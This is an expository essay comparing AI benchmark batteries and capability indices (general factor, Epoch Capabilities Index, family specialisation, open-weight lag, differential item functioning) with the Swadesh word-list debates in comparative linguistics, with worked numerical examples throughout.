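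The best core also depends on its purpose. When benchmarks were selected to keep models in the right order instead of recovering their scores, the first five were GPQA Diamond, BrowseComp, Codeforces, DROP and ScreenSpot-Pro. Only two of these are also in the core selected to recover scores. Chosen sets did clearly better than random ones at every size from one to ten, so the choice matters for a very small set, even if a general factor dominates the scores.

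A stricter test imitated the release of a new model. For each of 27 models, from DeepSeek-R1 to GPT-5.1, BenchPress predicted scores using only the results of models released earlier and a few randomly selected scores of the new one. The median error was 9.20 points with one known score, 4.83 with five and 2.57 with ten. The known scores again count as zero errors, which lowers the median most for models with few scores. Grok 3 Beta has 21 scores, so revealing ten makes nearly half its errors zero, and its median error drops to 0.5 points. For Claude Sonnet 4.5, which has 79 scores, the median error is 7.0 points with five known scores and 5.7 with ten.

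For their main ranking result, Zeng and Papailiopoulos hid half of each model's scores, predicted them, and checked whether pairs of models came out in the right order on each benchmark. The order was right for 92.1% of pairs whose true scores were at least five points apart, and for 83.8% of all pairs that were not tied. Based on these figures and the numbers of pairs, the order was right for roughly 56% of pairs less than five points apart, compared with the 50% expected from guessing. This estimate treats the published figures, which are medians over benchmarks, as overall shares. With only the five benchmarks chosen for ranking, 86.3% of the pairs at least five points apart were in the right order.

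Leading models are often less than four points apart. When version 5 of the Intelligence Index came out, Claude Opus 5.5 had 58 points, GPT-6 Astra 57 and GPT-6.1 Sol 55. Google's best model, Gemini 4 Argon, had 50. The error in an index would be smaller than the error on one benchmark, because errors on different benchmarks partly cancel. A median error of four points on each benchmark implies a standard deviation of about six if the errors follow a normal distribution. If the errors are also independent, averaging nine equally weighted benchmarks reduces the standard deviation to about two, or about 2.8 for the difference between two models. Even on these generous assumptions, predicted scores could not reliably put the top three in order, though they would usually place Gemini 4 Argon below Claude Opus 5.5.

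The general factor is therefore good support for using a battery to separate strong models from weak ones, but much weaker support for claiming that one leading model is a point or two ahead of another.

### The Epoch Capabilities Index

The research group Epoch AI combines benchmarks without setting their weights by hand. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, describe the method behind its Epoch Capabilities Index. It applies a formula much like the item response model to whole benchmarks:

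score = σ(α(C − D))

The model's capability C replaces θ, the benchmark's difficulty D replaces b, and the slope α replaces a. The function σ(x) is 1 / (1 + exp(−x)). The slope is large if the benchmark's tasks are about equally hard, because a small gain in capability then lets the model solve many more of them.

The fitted capability of GPT-5 is 2.65 and that of Claude Opus 4 is 2.26. On an imaginary benchmark with a difficulty of 2.5 and a slope of 3, GPT-5 should score σ(3 × 0.15), or 61%, and Claude Opus 4 should score σ(3 × −0.24), or 33%. A computer finds the capabilities (C), difficulties (D) and slopes (α) that bring the predicted scores as close as possible to the real ones. Ho and colleagues used 1,324 scores of 179 models on 38 benchmarks. Two models can be compared even if they took none of the same benchmarks, provided that other models link the benchmarks.

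Like θ, C depends on the mix of tests. If 30 of the 38 benchmarks tested coding, it would mostly describe coding ability.

Ho and colleagues checked how much their results depended on the choice of benchmarks by dropping some at random and refitting the formula. With all 38 benchmarks, they estimated that the capability of the leading models had risen by 0.55 units a year, roughly the distance from GPT-4.5 to GPT-5. With the reduced sets, the median estimate was 0.54 and the range was 0.43 to 0.64, so the finding that leading models improved at about this pace does not depend on any one benchmark.

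This test addresses only part of the objection. It measures the speed of progress, not the order of individual models, and the ten best models were within about 0.2 units of each other, which is less than five months of progress. It also only removes benchmarks from Epoch's collection and never adds any that Epoch left out. Linguists had the same problem with the shorter lists they took from Swadesh's list.

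Comparing indices from different organisations avoids some of this. Epoch and Artificial Analysis use different test batteries, but their indices had the same models at the top in late 2026. In October, Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra shared first place on Epoch's index (Mantell and Stewart, 2026, *The Epoch Brief*) and were the top two on Artificial Analysis's Intelligence Index, one point apart. In November, Claude Fable 5.2 set a record of 174 on Epoch's index (Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart, 2026, *The Epoch Brief*) and also led the Progress Index, on which Artificial Analysis tracks models over time.

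### "Claudiness"

Ho and colleagues also looked for families that are better at some things than their overall level would suggest, by comparing actual scores with those that the formula predicts. Claude models did better than predicted on SWE-bench Verified, a coding benchmark, and several did worse on GeoBench, which uses images. For Google's Gemini models the pattern was the other way round. Ho and colleagues call this weak evidence that the two developers optimise for different abilities. (Single items within a benchmark can also favour one family.)

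Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness* looks for such patterns in all the benchmarks at once. Its author, Greg Burnham, used principal component analysis, which finds the weighted sum of benchmark scores that varies most between models, then the one that varies most among those unrelated to the first, and so on. The first component captured about half of the variation. Its weights were all positive and fairly even, with 0.30 for GPQA Diamond and 0.19 for the hardest tier of FrontierMath, so it is again a kind of general capability. The largest weights in the second component had mixed signs:

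| Benchmark | What it tests | Weight |
|---|---|---|
| The Agent Company | Office work in a simulated firm | 0.42 |
| OSUniverse | Operating a computer | 0.37 |
| OSWorld | Operating a computer | 0.35 |
| Factorio Learning Environment | Building factories in a video game | 0.33 |
| FrontierMath Tier 4 | Research-level mathematics | −0.26 |
| VPCT | Physical reasoning from pictures | −0.28 |
| VideoMME | Understanding video | −0.35 |

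Burnham first interpreted this as being good at long practical tasks but bad at vision and perhaps at mathematics. A colleague who saw it said "it's Claude", and the five models with the highest values were all Claude models, while the five with the lowest were all from OpenAI. On this evidence, a set of test items with many computer-use tasks would favour Anthropic's models over OpenAI's, and one with more mathematics and video would favour OpenAI's.

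The evidence is not strong. Burnham compared the components with those of random data of the same shape, and the second component was only borderline statistically significant. Many models had no scores on many of the benchmarks, so he filled each gap with an average of the scores of the five most similar models. If the models most similar to a Claude model were other Claude models, this would have made the family look more uniform than it is.

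The second dimension that Zeng and Papailiopoulos found offers some support. Four of the five models at its coding end are Claude models, GPT-5.4 is among the five at the other end, and competition mathematics is again on the side away from Claude. But web search, also a practical, multi-step task, is on that side too, so the two dimensions are not the same. The two analyses probably also share many published scores. When Zeng and Papailiopoulos removed all other models by the same developer before predicting a model's scores, the errors did not change significantly at their threshold of 0.01, though one of the two measures came close (p = 0.011 and p = 0.094).

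How similar model rankings will remain across test batteries depends on why the general factor exists. Burnham describes two possible worlds. In the "deep" world, a single underlying ability governs how well a model does on seemingly unrelated tasks, so improving it improves performance on all of them. In the "contingent" world, the abilities are separate and each takes its own work, but scores still rise together because customers want models that can do many things and developers fund all of that work at once.

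Benchmarks may rank models similarly because the skills they test are deeply linked, or because developers have been working towards similar targets. Existing scores look much the same in either case. If the skills are linked, a tester could add a benchmark for a neglected skill and expect it to rank the models roughly as the others do. If the agreement comes from shared targets, a benchmark for a skill that only one developer had trained for could produce quite a different order, and so could a change in what customers want.

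Burnham takes Claudiness as a little evidence for the contingent world. Anthropic had concentrated on coding and similar practical tasks, and its models did not also become exceptional at advanced mathematics. He considers the heavy spending on specialised training data better evidence, though developers might spend that money even if skills transferred well between tasks. A more direct test would be to measure something unusual, on a benchmark that no model has trained on, and see whether the scores follow general capability. But outsiders don't know what the models saw in training, so they can't tell what would be unusual for the models.

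### When weights reverse an order

When models specialise in different skills, their ranking can depend on how much each skill counts. For example, an invented model X scores 70 on coding and 50 on mathematics, while model Y scores 50 on coding and 70 on mathematics. If coding counts three times as much as mathematics, X gets 0.75 × 70 + 0.25 × 50 = 65 and Y gets 55. If mathematics counts three times as much, these scores are reversed. With equal weights, the models tie at 60. Adding test items would not settle which is better overall, because the models really differ and the answer depends on how much the user values each skill.

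Changing the weights can reverse the order of two models only when each scores higher than the other in some category. The general factor makes this rare for models that are far apart, since the stronger one usually scores higher in every category. Models that are close in general capability differ mainly in their specialities, so their order depends much more on the weights.

Ranking models on a single benchmark can reverse their order on version 5 of the Intelligence Index. *Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index v5 基准上线* (Yang, 2026) reports that DeepSeek V4.1 Flash scored 28% on FrontierCode 2.0 and Gemini 4 Argon 25.7%, but on the whole index DeepSeek's model had only 32 points to Gemini's 50. FrontierCode would have to make up about 90% of the index, instead of 15%, for DeepSeek's model to draw level. Its lead of 2.3 percentage points on 132 tasks could also be chance. Any reasonable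 general index would put Gemini 4 Argon ahead of DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, but might not preserve the order of Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra, which are one point apart.

### How far open-weight models are behind

Estimates of the gap between open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, and the best closed ones show how much a published conclusion can vary with the test items. Analysts usually express the gap as a lag, the time since a closed model first matched the score of today's best open-weight model. To calculate it, Raschka (2026) used the Progress Index in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, Epoch AI used its Capabilities Index, and Barry used a cybersecurity version of Epoch's index in *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*. *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* reports results from the UK AI Security Institute's own tests.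 *How far behind are open models?*, a post on the forum LessWrong, separates public benchmarks from private ones, whose questions developers can't access.

| Estimate | Test items | Date | Lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| Raschka | General (Progress Index) | 3 December 2026 | 93 days |
| Epoch AI | General (Capabilities Index) | Average from January 2026 | 4 months |
| Barry | Cybersecurity | October 2026 | 6–7 months |
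| AISI | Cybersecurity | July 2026 | 4–7 months |
| *How far behind are open models?* | 9 public benchmarks | First half of 2026 | 4–6 months |
| *How far behind are open models?* | 8 private benchmarks | First half of 2026 | 8–10 months |

Timing explains part of the difference between Raschka's figure and Barry's, which together make open-weight models look twice as far behind on cybersecurity as in general. Barry's best open-weight model was GLM-5.3, whereas Raschka's was Kimi K3.1 Pro, whose weights came out on November 4, after Barry's estimate. A lag is shortest just after a strong open-weight release and then grows by a day every day until the next one. Kimi's lag was 64 days when its weights came out and 93 days on December 3, though neither the model nor its score had changed.

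Epoch's two estimates allow a fairer comparison because they come from the same organisation and use related indices. They still suggest a longer lag in cybersecurity, with six to seven months compared to a general lag of four months. But the general figure is an average over earlier months, while the cybersecurity figure is for October. AISI's range for cybersecurity, based on two older open-weight models, starts at four months, so it overlaps with Epoch's general figure. The lag may well be longer in cybersecurity, but we can't tell from these estimates how much longer.

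The LessWrong post holds the date and the authors constant and still finds that the lag on private benchmarks is about twice that on public ones. Developers of open-weight models may train more closely towards the public tests, or the private benchmarks may happen to test skills at which closed models are further ahead. These explanations are hard to tell apart with 17 benchmarks and about 110 scores in all.

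The launch of version 5 of the Intelligence Index is the closest thing to an experiment. On the previous version, the best open-weight model was 3 points behind the leader. On the new one, which puts 60% of the weight on private test sets or held-out answers, the gap was 12 points. Points on the two versions are not exactly equivalent, but changing the evaluations did not change what any model could do, so most of the widening must come from the items and their weights. A smaller update in August, which replaced the models that grade answers and updated one evaluation, had left the rankings "largely consistent", according to Artificial Analysis (2026).

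The 12-point gap also depended on counting Kimi K3.1 Pro as an open-weight model a week before anyone could download it. The best model whose weights were already available scored 32 points, 26 fewer than Claude Opus 5.5. All of these test batteries place the best open-weight model behind the best closed one, but their estimates of the lag range from three to ten months.

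## Words that do not exist, or do not correspond, in every language

The other objection to the Swadesh list is that comparing languages on it requires each language to have a comparable word for every meaning, and some don't. This objection would remain even if linguists agreed on which meanings to include. Swadesh conceded in 1952 that no list could work "perfectly for all languages", but he thought it would be enough to leave out a troublesome meaning now and then.

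### What universality requires

Swadesh's test of universality was mainly about things, which had to be familiar everywhere. But people can have a thing without having a word for exactly that thing. Everyone has hands, yet Russian "ruka" covers the arm as well. For comparing languages, a perfectly universal meaning would be one for which every language had exactly one ordinary word, and for which any resemblance between those words came from common descent. A meaning can fall short of this in three ways:

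- a language has no word for it;
- a language has several words for it, and the compiler must pick one;
- a language has a word for it, but something other than descent explains the word's form.

Hoijer took the objection furthest in his 1956 critique. *Investigations in item stability* reports his argument that every culture divides up meanings differently, so the words of two languages never correspond one to one. The linguist Cowan replied in 1959 that on this view no two word lists would be valid, which would unsettle all of comparative linguistics. Cowan's reply identifies an unwelcome consequence of Hoijer's view but doesn't show that the view is false.

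A better reply is that some meanings have words in more languages than others. All 41 languages in the Leipzig–Jakarta study have words for "where", "there" and "stand", but only a few have words for "netbag" and "tumpline" (a carrying strap worn across the head). The study's score shows where words are missing, but not whether the recorded words match in meaning. A specialist in Russian would enter "ruka" for "hand", although "ruka" also covers the arm.

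An inexact match often matters little for tracing descent. Polish "ręka", like Russian "ruka", covers both the hand and the arm, and the two words are cognates however the list labels the item. Swadesh's rules allow for this by accepting a single word with a broader meaning. Inexact matches cause more difficulty when the compiler has no word to enter or several to choose from.

### Meanings without a word

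Swadesh's 200 meanings include "three", "four" and "five", but many Australian languages have no specific roots for numbers above two. Dolgopolsky removed the numbers from 3 to 100 from his list of stable meanings because of this gap. A fieldworker can usually obtain some expression for "four", but it may be a phrase such as "two two", and entering it would count the evidence from the word for "two" twice. Swadesh had already dropped the numbers from six to ten, and his 100-meaning list has only "one" and "two".

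In other cases a language expresses the meaning, but not with a separate word. In its *Swadesh list*, FirstVoices tells people collecting words that their language may not have separate words for the pronouns at the top, and that they needn't worry about gaps. Swadesh considered "behind", "above" and "beneath", but found them hard to match across languages because of differences in grammar.

A compiler who wants to avoid gaps can fill them with words of similar meaning. The American Museum of Natural History's *uto aztecan notes on data set* describes such decisions for Uto-Aztecan, a language family of the western United States and Mexico. The compilers worked from published sets of related words, and many of the meanings in those sets did not exactly match Swadesh's. Under "die" they rejected Luiseño words for an eclipse and for a knot in wood. For "swim" they accepted a Tubar word that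 means "walk about, crawl, swim". Both decisions are sensible, but another compiler might reasonably have left the Tubar slot empty.

### Several words for one slot

German has two common verbs for "kill": "töten", which is related to English "dead", and "umbringen", which is related to English "bring" (the example is from Häuser, Jäger and Stamatakis, 2024, *Computational Approaches for Integrating out Subjectivity in Cognate Synonym Selection*). Dutch has both verbs, as "doden" and "ombrengen". A linguist who enters "töten" for German and "ombrengen" for Dutch will record a mismatch between two languages that share both words.

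When two words fit an item, Swadesh advised taking the more common one. Sarah Gudschinsky, who wrote an introduction to lexicostatistics in 1956, advised tossing a coin, which at least prevents linguists from choosing the word that suits their theory. But the choice can still change which other languages a language matches. In the Austronesian Basic Vocabulary Database, for example, one language has two roots under "to eat" that belong to different cognate sets. "Áni" means to eat something, and "mʷéŋé" also means cooked food.

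Navajo is a harder case because it has no general verb for "give", a meaning on both of Swadesh's lists. The verb stem depends on what is being given. There is one stem for a compact solid object such as a stone, another for something long and stiff, another for something flat and flexible such as a blanket, and several more. Under Swadesh's rules, the slot should therefore stay empty. If a linguist instead enters the stem for stones in Navajo and the stem for blankets in a related language, the entries may not match even if both languages have both stems.

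A Navajo word list can still be made. In the same year as his critique, Hoijer published an article on the chronology of Navajo and its relatives, from which Belyaev compiled the list in *Wordlist Navaho*. Hoijer's objection is better understood as a doubt about what a match or mismatch proves. It applies most strongly to lexicostatistics, which traditionally allows one word per slot and a yes-or-no judgement. A linguist who looks for cognates by hand, however, can consider all the Navajo stems.

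### Resemblance without descent

Even when a language has a word for a meaning on the list, that word can mislead us about ancestry, usually because it was borrowed, but sometimes because it imitates a sound. The words for "mother" and "father", both among Swadesh's 200 meanings, can mislead us too. Unrelated languages have similar words for them, like "mama" and "papa", probably because babies make those sounds early.

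Sign languages are the extreme case. James Woodward, a linguist who studied the sign languages of Vietnam and Thailand, traced their inflated similarity on the standard Swadesh list to pointing signs. Two sign languages with no common history will have matching signs for "you" and "nose" if signers of both point.

Suppose that 20 of the 100 slots hold pointing signs that are the same in every sign language. Two unrelated sign languages that match in 5% of the other 80 slots will match in 24% of the whole list. Two related ones that match in 60% of the other slots will match in 68% of the whole list. The pointing signs add 19 percentage points to the unrelated pair's score and only 8 to the related pair's, so they also shrink the difference between the pairs. A longer list with the same proportion of pointing signs would have the same bias.

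Woodward's modified list of 100 meanings for sign languages leaves out "I", "you", "eye" and "nose". It also leaves out "eat", "drink", "one" and "two", presumably because signers tend to act out eating and drinking and hold up fingers for the numbers. It includes several meanings that Swadesh had dropped, such as "sister", "dance", "snow" and "wife". Whether a meaning is suitable depends on the languages being compared, so a list that is good for spoken languages can be bad for signed ones.

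### Two lists for the same language

If linguists often have to choose between words, two people who fill in the same list for the same language should sometimes disagree. Snee and colleagues measured how often they do. In Lexibank, a public collection of word lists in a standard format, they found ten pairs of datasets, each pair compiled by different researchers for the same language group. The ten groups belong to nine families. They used the dataset descriptions to match 70 languages that appeared in both datasets of a pair, then compared the entries for every meaning the two lists shared.

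To determine whether two entries were the same word, a program aligned their sounds and calculated a distance from 0 (nearly identical) to 1. Entries with a distance below 0.5 counted as the same word. Snee and colleagues also annotated the 15 Indo-European languages by hand, and the program's results matched theirs almost completely. They did not check the other families by hand.

On average, 83% of the translations gave the same word, but only 23% had identical transcriptions. The table gives the results for each group, with the average number of words that each of the two datasets lists per meaning. (The rows average 84% and 24%, slightly above the headline figures.)

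| Group | Languages matched | Words per meaning | Same word | Identical transcription |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Indo-European | 15 | 1.01 and 1.04 | 94% | 31% |
| Uralic | 5 | 1.12 and 1.17 | 87% | 23% |
| Uto-Aztecan | 3 | 1.22 and 1.00 | 87% | 24% |
| Tupian | 5 | 1.02 and 1.00 | 86% | 38% |
| Bai | 2 | 1.01 and 1.02 | 83% | 32% |
| Japonic | 6 | 1.01 and 1.02 | 83% | 31% |
| Koreanic | 13 | 1.01 and 1.01 | 82% | 6% |
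| Chadic | 5 | 1.04 and 1.11 | 79% | 11% |
| Dravidian | 4 | 1.39 and 1.01 | 79% | 6% |
| Chinese | 12 | 1.18 and 1.17 | 77% | 39% |

The figure for identical transcriptions is low mostly because linguists write the same sounds differently. Both Indo-European datasets have "viande" for French "meat", but only one marks its vowel as long, so the transcriptions differ. The Chinese lists have the most identical transcriptions of any group but the fewest matching words. The 83% is therefore the relevant figure for concerns about the choice of words.

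Some of the remaining 17% comes from the scoring method rather than from disagreement. If a list gives more than one word for a meaning, Snee and colleagues compare every possible pair and take the average. One Indo-European dataset adds "chair", which refers to human flesh, to "viande", so this slot scores 0.5 although both compilers chose "viande". Two lists that gave the same two synonyms would also score only 0.5. One of the Dravidian datasets has 1.39 words per meaning. If the extra words are spread one to a slot, 39% of the slots would score 0.5 instead of 1, which would explain nearly all of that group's 21-point shortfall.

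This can't explain the results for Tupian, Bai, Japonic and Koreanic, where both lists nearly always give one word and still differ in 14% to 18% of cases. Some of the differences are in meaning. For "big" in Paraguayan Guaraní, a Tupian language, one list has "gwasu", the ordinary word, and the other has "posogue", which is closer to "huge". Others are grammatical. For "yellow" in Urubú-Ka'apór, also Tupian, one list has the suffix "-ju" and the other has a verb form, "itawa", meaning "it is yellow".

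Snee and colleagues did not test how such differences affect language trees, but their effect on a cognate percentage has an upper limit. If a second compiler would choose a different word in 17 of 100 slots for one language, its percentage with any other language could change by at most 17 points. It would change by the full 17 only if every new word turned a match into a mismatch, or every one did the reverse. In practice many changes would cancel out or make no difference, but even a five-point shift could change which of two languages looks closer to a third.

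### Defining the meanings more tightly

The high rate for Indo-European suggests that more precise definitions are one remedy. Linguists of the Moscow school published such definitions for Swadesh's meanings in 2010. One of the two Indo-European datasets comes from a member of that school, and the school's principles strongly influenced the compilers of the other. When both teams know that "meat" means meat to eat, they are more likely to choose the same French word. The evidence is only suggestive, because Indo-European is also the most thoroughly studied family, and two teams with shared principles are not fully independent.

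A tighter definition can even settle the Navajo case. If the slot is defined as the verb in "give someone a stone", Navajo has exactly one answer, and the English answer remains "give". The choice of object is still arbitrary, since "give someone a blanket" would select a different Navajo stem, perhaps with a different history. But the list's author makes that choice once, publicly and for every language, instead of leaving it to each compiler.

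If a list's definitions are narrowed, older lists may no longer be comparable with new ones. Someone has to check whether each word in the older lists fits the new definition, which may be impossible for a language that nobody speaks any more. In 1952 Swadesh recommended that his colleagues keep to the original list or his slightly changed version for the time being, despite their defects, so that new results would be comparable with earlier ones. Narrow definitions can also create new gaps, because fewer languages have an ordinary word for a more exactly specified meaning.

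### Allowing synonyms

The compiler can instead enter every suitable word. Modern tree-building programs can handle this by giving each root its own column. Under "big", English gets a 1 for the root of "big" and a 1 for the root of "great", which it shares with German "groß" and Dutch "groot". Swedish and Norwegian get a 1 only for the root of "stor".

Häuser and colleagues tested this on 44 datasets. For each, they built one tree from all the synonyms and 100 more from random selections of one word per slot, much as with Gudschinsky's coin toss. They compared each tree with a standard classification by counting errors over sets of four languages, as Rama and Wichmann did. On average, the tree with all synonyms got 22% of these sets wrong, and the typical tree from a random selection got 25% wrong. The full tree was at least as good as the typical random one in 33 of the 44 datasets, and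 at most 7 percentage points worse in the other 11.

The averages hide some large effects. In five datasets, at least one of the 100 random selections produced a tree that had no groupings in common with the full tree. This may be less serious than it sounds, because the study accepted datasets with as few as five languages, and a tree of five languages has only two groupings. The trees also varied more when the data were hard to analyse, so the variation was only partly due to synonyms. A linguist who carefully picks the most ordinary word should do better than random selection. Still, in 13 datasets the error rate had a standard deviation of more than 5 points across the selections, so the random choice of words often mattered more than the 3-point difference in the averages.

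Researchers must also decide how to count synonyms. Häuser and colleagues tried giving each synonym full weight in its own column, giving two synonyms half weight each in separate columns, and putting the half weights in a single column. The first method clearly did best in 9 datasets, the second in 9 and the third in 11, with ties in the rest. Where full weight did best, its trees differed from the other methods' trees in about 60% of their groupings.

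Languages also become harder to compare if some compilers search more thoroughly for synonyms than others. The two Dravidian datasets, compiled by different teams, average 1.39 and 1.01 words per meaning. In the coding with full weights, a 0 means that the language has no word from that root for that meaning. A compiler who stops looking after the first word can record a 0 even though the language has one.

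Listing more than one word for a meaning also makes accidental resemblance more likely. If two unrelated words have a 5% chance of looking like cognates, listing two words per meaning in each language gives four comparisons and raises the chance of at least one match to about 19%. The risk is greatest for languages not yet shown to be related, because there are no established sound changes to rule out false matches. Language Log's *Ultraconserved words?* makes this criticism of a study by Mark Pagel and colleagues, which used 23 meanings to propose very ancient connections between language families. The Altaic part of their database had a single reconstructed word for only two of the 23.

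Matching words too loosely in meaning can also produce misleading correspondences. *Investigations in item stability* shows that, with enough freedom in meaning, Basque "hori" ("that"), "horma" ("ice") and "hiru" ("three") seem to correspond regularly to English "here", "hair" and "hundred", although nobody has demonstrated that the two languages are related.

### Leaving slots empty

Leaving a slot empty avoids a bad entry, and programs can treat it as unknown, so that it neither supports nor counts against any tree. Entering zeros would wrongly record that the language lacks every root in the slot. Grant (2009) recommends a question mark for such cases, though ideally a table of cognates would have no gaps.

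Gaps make scores less comparable because different pairs of languages are scored on different sets of meanings. Suppose two languages would share 60 of 100 words on a full list, but the compiler leaves 20 difficult slots empty, and the languages would have matched in only four of those. They now share 56 of 80, or 70%. Their history is the same, but they look ten points closer, and closer than another pair that shares 65% of a complete list. Random gaps would distort the scores much less, but the meanings that are hard to translate are unlikely to be a random selection.

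### Adapting the list to a region

In 1978 James Matisoff, a specialist in the languages of Southeast Asia, proposed his own list of 200 meanings. Concepticon's *Concept list Matisoff 1978 200* explains that he intended it as a counterpart to global lists such as Swadesh's, with items that were culturally and linguistically meaningful for Southeast Asia but not necessarily for other regions. Such a list only has to suit the languages being compared.

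Concepticon's *Concept list SIL 1980 281* describes another list for Southeast Asia, this one built on global lists, and *Concept list SIL 2002 436* describes its extension to 436 meanings. *Sidwell 2015 200* reports that, for the Austroasiatic languages, which include Vietnamese and Khmer, Sidwell merged Swadesh's lists with Matisoff's but followed none of them completely. Linguists can now choose from several lists for a single region, but percentages from different lists are no more comparable than those from Swadesh's own two lists.

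Claire Bowern and colleagues studied whether hunter-gatherers and small-scale farmers borrow basic words unusually often, using a list of 204 meanings adapted to 122 languages of Australia, Amazonia and western North America. The list included "mosquito" and the "we" that leaves out the listener, a distinction that English and many other languages don't make. On average, 5.1% of the words were loans, compared with 10.2% on an equivalent list in a worldwide sample. *Investigations in item stability* accepts this as evidence against unusually heavy borrowing, but notes that a list tailored to certain languages is not ideal for comparing them with others. Some of the five-point gap could come from the choice of meanings.

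Sidwell records which of his meanings are also on Swadesh's lists, so that linguists can compare languages within the region using the whole list and make comparisons beyond it using only the shared meanings. Comparisons using the shared meanings are less precise because there are fewer of them, and they still include Swadesh's difficult meanings.

### The same label on different things

Snee and colleagues had trouble with language labels before they compared any words. They first matched languages by their codes in a standard catalogue, which gave 75 pairs. One dataset used the same code for historical and modern varieties of Japanese, so some pairs compared different stages of the language. When the researchers matched the languages by hand instead, the same-word rate rose from 74% to 83% for Japonic and from 73% to 86% for Tupian.

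Each slot in a Swadesh list is labelled with an English word, but linguists can fill the same slot with words that differ in meaning. For "big", one linguist can enter a word meaning "big" and another a word meaning "huge", and the table will show no gap or error. The shared label therefore does not guarantee that they are comparing the same thing. Similarly, identical wording does not guarantee measurement invariance, the corresponding requirement for items in a capability battery.

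## Whether a test item measures the same thing in every model family

For AI tests, the linguists' requirement of universality means that every model has to be able to take the item, and that the item has to draw on the same ability in every family. Testers can usually check the first condition from the kinds of input a model accepts, but the second is much harder to establish.

### Items that some models cannot take

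A text-only model cannot take an item that contains a picture, just as a language without a word for "four" cannot fill that slot in a word list. Some items need a web browser or a command line, which the tester may not provide. Others are in a language that the model has hardly learned. In each case the tester, like the compiler of a word list, can either count the item as a zero or leave it out.

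Whether the tester counts missing answers as zeros or leaves them out can change which model ranks higher. Suppose a test has 80 text items and 20 picture items. A text-only model solves 48 of the text items, while a model that accepts pictures solves 44 of the text items and 10 of the picture items. If missing answers count as zeros, the text-only model scores 48% and ranks below the other model, which scores 54%. If the tester leaves them out, the text-only model scores 60% and ranks above it.

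A zero is easier to defend here than on a word list, where a missing entry is little evidence about a language's ancestry. A model that cannot process pictures cannot do visual work, so the zero is accurate if the tester wants to cover everything a user might ask for. But if the tester wants to measure reasoning and uses pictures only to present the puzzles, the zero wrongly counts a missing form of input as poor reasoning.

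### Measurement invariance and differential item functioning

For the second requirement, psychologists have an exact definition, which William Meredith published in 1993 and Sühr, Dorner and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, apply to AI. Let X be the answers to a test, ξ the ability it is meant to measure and g the group a test-taker belongs to. The test has measurement invariance if

F(X | ξ = y, g) = F(X | ξ = y)

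for every level of ability y and every group g, where F is the probability distribution of the answers. In other words, once we know a model's ability, learning its family tells us nothing more about how it will answer.

For a single item marked right or wrong, this means that models of equal ability have the same chance of success in every family. An item that breaks the rule has differential item functioning, or DIF. The item response model can represent DIF with an extra term for each family:

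P(correct) = σ(a(θ − b) + δ)

As before, θ is ability, b is difficulty, a is discrimination and σ turns any number into a probability. The new term, δ, is the family's advantage or disadvantage on this item. Under invariance it is zero for every family. If it is −0.6 for one family, a model that would otherwise have an even chance has only a 35% chance. (Discrimination can also differ between families, which this formula leaves out.)

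A family's lower score does not by itself show bias. Suppose there are two families, A and B, and each model is either strong or weak in the ability being tested. Three quarters of A's models are strong, but only one quarter of B's are. The table shows how often the models answer two items correctly.

| Item | Strong models of A | Strong models of B | Weak models of A | Weak models of B | All of A | All of B |
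|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 80% | 80% | 40% | 40% | 70% | 50% |
| 2 | 60% | 80% | 20% | 40% | 50% | 50% |

On item 1, family B scores 20 points lower than family A, but the item has no DIF. Strong models do equally well in both families, as do weak ones, and B's average is lower because A has more strong models. On item 2, the two families have the same overall score, but the item has DIF against A, whose models score 20 points lower than B's models of equal ability. A tester therefore can't detect DIF from the families' averages alone and has to compare models of equal ability.

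Sühr and colleagues argue against assuming invariance between models. MMLU, the predecessor of MMLU-Pro, has 14,042 questions, including 1,763 on law and 303 on chemistry. If a developer trains a model further on legal texts and it answers 10% more of the law questions correctly, its total score rises by about 1.3 points. The same improvement in chemistry would add only 0.2 points. Sühr and colleagues consider it absurd to say that the legal training raised the model's general intelligence. They object to treating MMLU scores as measurements of a trait that all the models share, but not to ranking models by those scores on a leaderboard.

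### An experiment with near ties

*Are Near-Tied LLM Rankings Robust to Family-DIF-Guided Benchmark Recomposition?* (Zheng and Yang, 2026) is the most direct test of whether DIF affects comparisons between families. It uses a public collection of right and wrong answers by thousands of open-weight models on five benchmarks: MMLU; MMLU-Pro; BIG-Bench Hard (BBH), a set of difficult reasoning tasks; HellaSwag, which asks for the most plausible continuation of a text; and WinoGrande, which asks which of two things a sentence refers to.

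Zheng and Yang assigned models to five families by name: Qwen, Llama, Gemma, Mistral (including Mixtral) and Phi. Many of these models are modified versions uploaded by other people, and one uploader's models may resemble each other for reasons unrelated to the family. Zheng and Yang therefore kept at most five models from each uploader in each family. They also split the uploaders in half, so that the models used to choose items never came from the same uploader as the models being ranked.

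The procedure had five steps:

1. Using one half of the uploaders, estimate each model's abilities from its answers, without information about its family.
2. For each item, estimate how much better or worse each family did than those abilities predict. The gap between the most favoured and the least favoured family is the item's DIF.
3. Sort the items by subject and easiness, and keep the half of each group with the least DIF.
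4. Score the models in the other half of the uploaders on these low-DIF items, and compare their ranking with the one from the full benchmark.
5. Swap the two halves and repeat.

Each group of items kept its original weight. If a group of 40 history questions of similar difficulty lost 20, each of the remaining 20 counted double. The low-DIF test therefore had the same mix of subjects and roughly the same difficulty as the full test.

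Halving a test's length will reorder some models by chance. To allow for this, Zheng and Yang drew 1,000 random subsets with as many items from each group as the low-DIF subset. They then counted how often the order reversed in near ties, meaning pairs of models from different families and uploaders whose scores on the full test were at most one percentage point apart. The random column gives the median across the 1,000 subsets.

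| Benchmark | Kendall's tau, full and low-DIF rankings | Near ties | Reversed on low-DIF items | Reversed on random items | Excess (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU-Pro | 0.924 | 308 | 47.1% | 18.5% | 28.6 |
| BBH | 0.915 | 2,226 | 42.1% | 25.2% | 16.9 |
| MMLU | 0.930 | 3,235 | 40.7% | 16.3% | 24.4 |
| HellaSwag | 0.948 | 4,533 | 30.9% | 11.4% | 19.5 |
| WinoGrande | 0.900 | 5,574 | 33.8% | 34.7% | −0.9 |

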